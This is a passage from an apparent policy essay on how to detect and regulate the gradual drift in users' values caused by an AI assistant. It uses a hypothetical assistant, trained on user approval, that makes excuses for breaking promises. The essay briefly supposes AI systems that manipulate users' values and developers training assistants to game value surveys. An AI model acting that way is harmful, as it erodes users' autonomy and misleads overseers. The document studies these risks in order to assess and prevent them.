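*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces how a hazard leads through an event to a consequence, with no need for an attacker. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, AI with general abilities (the hazard) displaces human labour (the event), and people lose autonomy (the consequence). General abilities are mostly desirable, so Chin expects much of the remedy to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

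Calling decades of job losses an "event" is a little strained. Chin's pathway for environmental damage is a better model for the assistant, because in it the harm is continuous and no single event triggers it. An assessor could trace a path from training on user approval to easy excuses, then to a habit of cancelling, and finally to friends who no longer rely on each other. Researchers would then know what to measure at each stage. But Chin's pathways don't include probabilities or severities, so a developer can't use them to decide when to act.

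Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do use quantities. For deliberate misuse, they calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

One formula for AI risk subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI and adjusts for how openly the developer releases the model. It covers attacks, but it can also cover a chronic effect if assessors let the chance of harm grow with use.

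Suppose the assistant's users make a billion promises a month, and each month of drift leads them to break one more in every thousand that they would otherwise have kept. They break 78 million extra promises in the first year and 654 million in the fifth. If each costs $110 on average, the harm is about $8.6 billion in the first year, $72 billion in the fifth, and $200 billion over all five. An assessor who measured the first year and assumed the harm would be the same every year would estimate only about a fifth of the five-year total.

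This calculation is in one respect easier to check than one about biological weapons, because the assistant's effects would occur every day. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can compare the estimates with real outcomes, which is partly why Anterola and colleagues couldn't set a usable threshold for biological weapons. However, the $110 figure covers only wasted time, money and similar losses, so the assessor would still have to decide whether to add anything for the change in the users themselves.

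Anterola and colleagues can't yet model how AI that speeds up AI research would cause harm, so they instead set the threshold at progress at least five times faster than a historical trend for at least three months. They calculate that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, reached about 2.7 times the trend.

A similar rule for values would need only regular surveys. Suppose a country's average commitment to promises normally falls by 0.03 standard deviations a year, and a third of the population starts using the assistant. The yearly drift of 0.24 that it causes among users would lower the national average by a further 0.08. The total fall of 0.11 is almost four times the trend, so a rule set at five times the trend would miss it. A lower limit would catch the drift, but rapid moral progress, such as the growth in support for same-sex marriage, might also trigger it. Crossing the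 limit would be a reason to investigate but would not establish harm.

### Long-term comparison groups

A developer can measure its own product's effects by keeping a randomly chosen group of users, which technology companies call a holdout group, on a different version for a long time. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe how Google used long experiments to find out whether seeing more adverts taught people to ignore them. Google showed one group more adverts than another, then showed both groups the same number, so any remaining difference in how they behaved must have come from a change in the users.

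The assistant's developer could give a million new users a version that always mentions the other person's side before it offers an excuse, and give another million the ordinary version. After a year, the developer could switch everybody to the same version and ask about their promises. If only 5% replied, each group would still have 50,000 people, enough to detect a difference as small as one month's drift. Academic researchers have far fewer participants.

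The comparison would show only the difference between the two versions, so if both weakened people's commitment equally, the developer would see no effect. The developer could deny a third group access to the assistant, but many of them would probably use a competitor's.

Users might also object to being in an experiment they hadn't agreed to. In 2014 Facebook researchers reported that they had changed the number of emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 people, none of whom had specifically consented. The measured effect was tiny, but the study provoked a strong public reaction. A developer could use volunteers instead, as long as it assigned them to versions at random. However, people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

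A developer that dislikes the results can also stop the research. According to court filings that became public in 2025, Meta found in 2020 that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely, and then ended the project. Meta said the study's method was flawed, which may be true, but outsiders couldn't judge while only Meta had the data.

### Reach, hours and access to data

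Regulators could require long-term studies of widely used products, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. Existing rules already base some requirements on how many people use a service. China requires a safety assessment when a companion service reaches a certain size, and the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

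Hours of use matter as well as reach. If the assistant's users each spend five minutes a day with it, they spend a total of about 3 billion hours a year. A companion app with 200,000 users who each spend three hours a day on it accounts for about 7% as many hours, but each user spends 36 times as long on it. A sensible rule would apply to any product that passed a threshold for either total hours or hours per heavy user.

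Such a rule would cover the assistant from early on, but it would also cover map apps and word games, so it should trigger a fairly cheap first study rather than a ban. Companies might try to stay under the limits by dividing one assistant into several products, so a regulator would need the power to count them together.

Outside researchers also need to know how much people use a product. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. A comparable rule for assistants could let researchers obtain each volunteer's hours of use and link them to the volunteer's answers about promises. Researchers would still need random assignment or repeated surveys, because hours of use alone don't show what effect the product had.

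### Standards for how influence happens

All these methods leave someone to decide which changes are bad. Process standards are meant to avoid this by judging how a system influences people, without taking a position on which values are right. A simple version would require the developer to disclose what it trains the system to do and what it knows about long-term effects. The system would have to present opposing reasons when it gives advice on a disputed matter, and users would have to be able to leave easily, without being pressured to stay or losing their data.

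Testers could check much of this before release. They could give the assistant 1,000 everyday dilemmas and count how often it mentions the other person's interests. If it did so in 150 cases, the developer could retrain it to do so in 800 without making it tell users to keep their promises. Some users would still cancel dinner with a friend, but they would have considered that the friend had already cooked.

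Testers can check a process standard for bias by reversing the direction of the influence. A second assistant might make people stricter about promises by dwelling on the friend's disappointment and never mentioning that the user is exhausted. A neutral tester should mark it down as much as the first. Testers who objected only to the assistant that made people more relaxed would be enforcing a view about promises.

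A standard could pass this test and still favour some ways of life. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), Christian parents in Tennessee objected to school reading books that exposed their children to other beliefs. The court ruled that exposure alone did not violate their religious freedom. That may be the right rule for a state school, but it favours people who want to keep examining their convictions over people who think some convictions shouldn't be examined.

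Somebody also has to choose the opposing reasons. Few people would want an assistant to present the case for slavery whenever a child asked about abolition, so testers need a list of questions on which reasonable people disagree, and compiling it requires value judgements.

Ease of leaving is also less neutral than it sounds. Marriages, religious vows and promises are valuable partly because they are hard to get out of. Requiring a company to let people delete an app is uncontroversial, but applying the same standard to every influence would favour the relaxed attitude to commitment that the assistant encourages.

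In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect, and thought the second was impossible in practice. Process standards can be fairly neutral in aim, because they don't set out to make people stricter or more relaxed, but they can't be neutral in effect. A developer could reduce the bias by letting an adult ask for advice from within her own religion, without hearing the opposing case, but a cult would want its recruits to choose the same setting.

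Meeting the standards doesn't guarantee that the drift will stop. Users may start to skip the sentence about the friend, as frequent flyers ignore the safety announcement. Process standards therefore work better when assessors also measure what happens to users.

### The four obstacles

The table gives rough judgements of how far each method overcomes the four obstacles to assessing value corruption. The consent column covers whether a method gives assessors evidence other than users' approval.

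| Method | Reliance on capability thresholds | No incident or victim | Disputes over which changes are bad | Deference to consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference dose | Avoids it | Overcomes it | Remain | Partly overcomes it, by measuring effects |
| Drug-style monitoring | Avoids it | Overcomes it with population records, not with reports | Remain | Partly overcomes it, by measuring effects |
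| Cumulative assessment | Avoids it | Overcomes it | Remain | Partly overcomes it, by counting effects on everyone |
| STPA | Avoids it | Overcomes it | Remain, in the choice of losses | Partly overcomes it, if non-users help choose the losses |
| Pathway models | Avoid it | Mostly overcome it | Remain | Little help |
| Expected harm | Avoids it, if adapted to long-term use | Overcomes it | Remain, beyond ordinary costs | Partly overcomes it, by counting costs to others |
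| Holdout groups | Avoid it | Overcome it | Remain | Partly overcome it, by giving users something to be informed about |
| Reach and hours triggers | Avoid it | Overcome it | Remain | Little help |
| Access to usage data | Avoids it | Partly overcomes it | Remain | Little help |
| Process standards | Avoid it | Overcome it | Partly reduced | Partly overcome it, by improving what users know |

No method removes the dispute over which changes are bad. Process standards reduce it most, because people who disagree about promises can often agree that an adviser shouldn't hide half the considerations. The other methods can at least make the dispute more specific, so that people argue about whether a measured change is bad rather than whether anything has changed.

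Better measurement reduces privacy. A conversation about getting out of dinner can reveal an affair or an illness, and removing names may not disguise the people involved. Researchers could often use only volunteers' hours of use and survey answers, without reading the conversations, but they would then learn less about what caused the change.

Developers also have to choose whether to run a year-long trial before or after each release. If they ran it before, the model would often be out of date by the time anyone could use it, and people would lose a year of good advice. If they ran it after, users would drift by 0.24 standard deviations before the results came in. Releasing the model to a few million users first would limit the harm but make everyone else wait.

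Regulators would also gain discretion. An official who decides which losses an STPA covers, or which effects count as adverse, could include disrespect for the government. Even if a law only required companies to measure changes in people's values and publish the results, someone would have to decide which values to measure, and developers might train their assistants to improve the scores.
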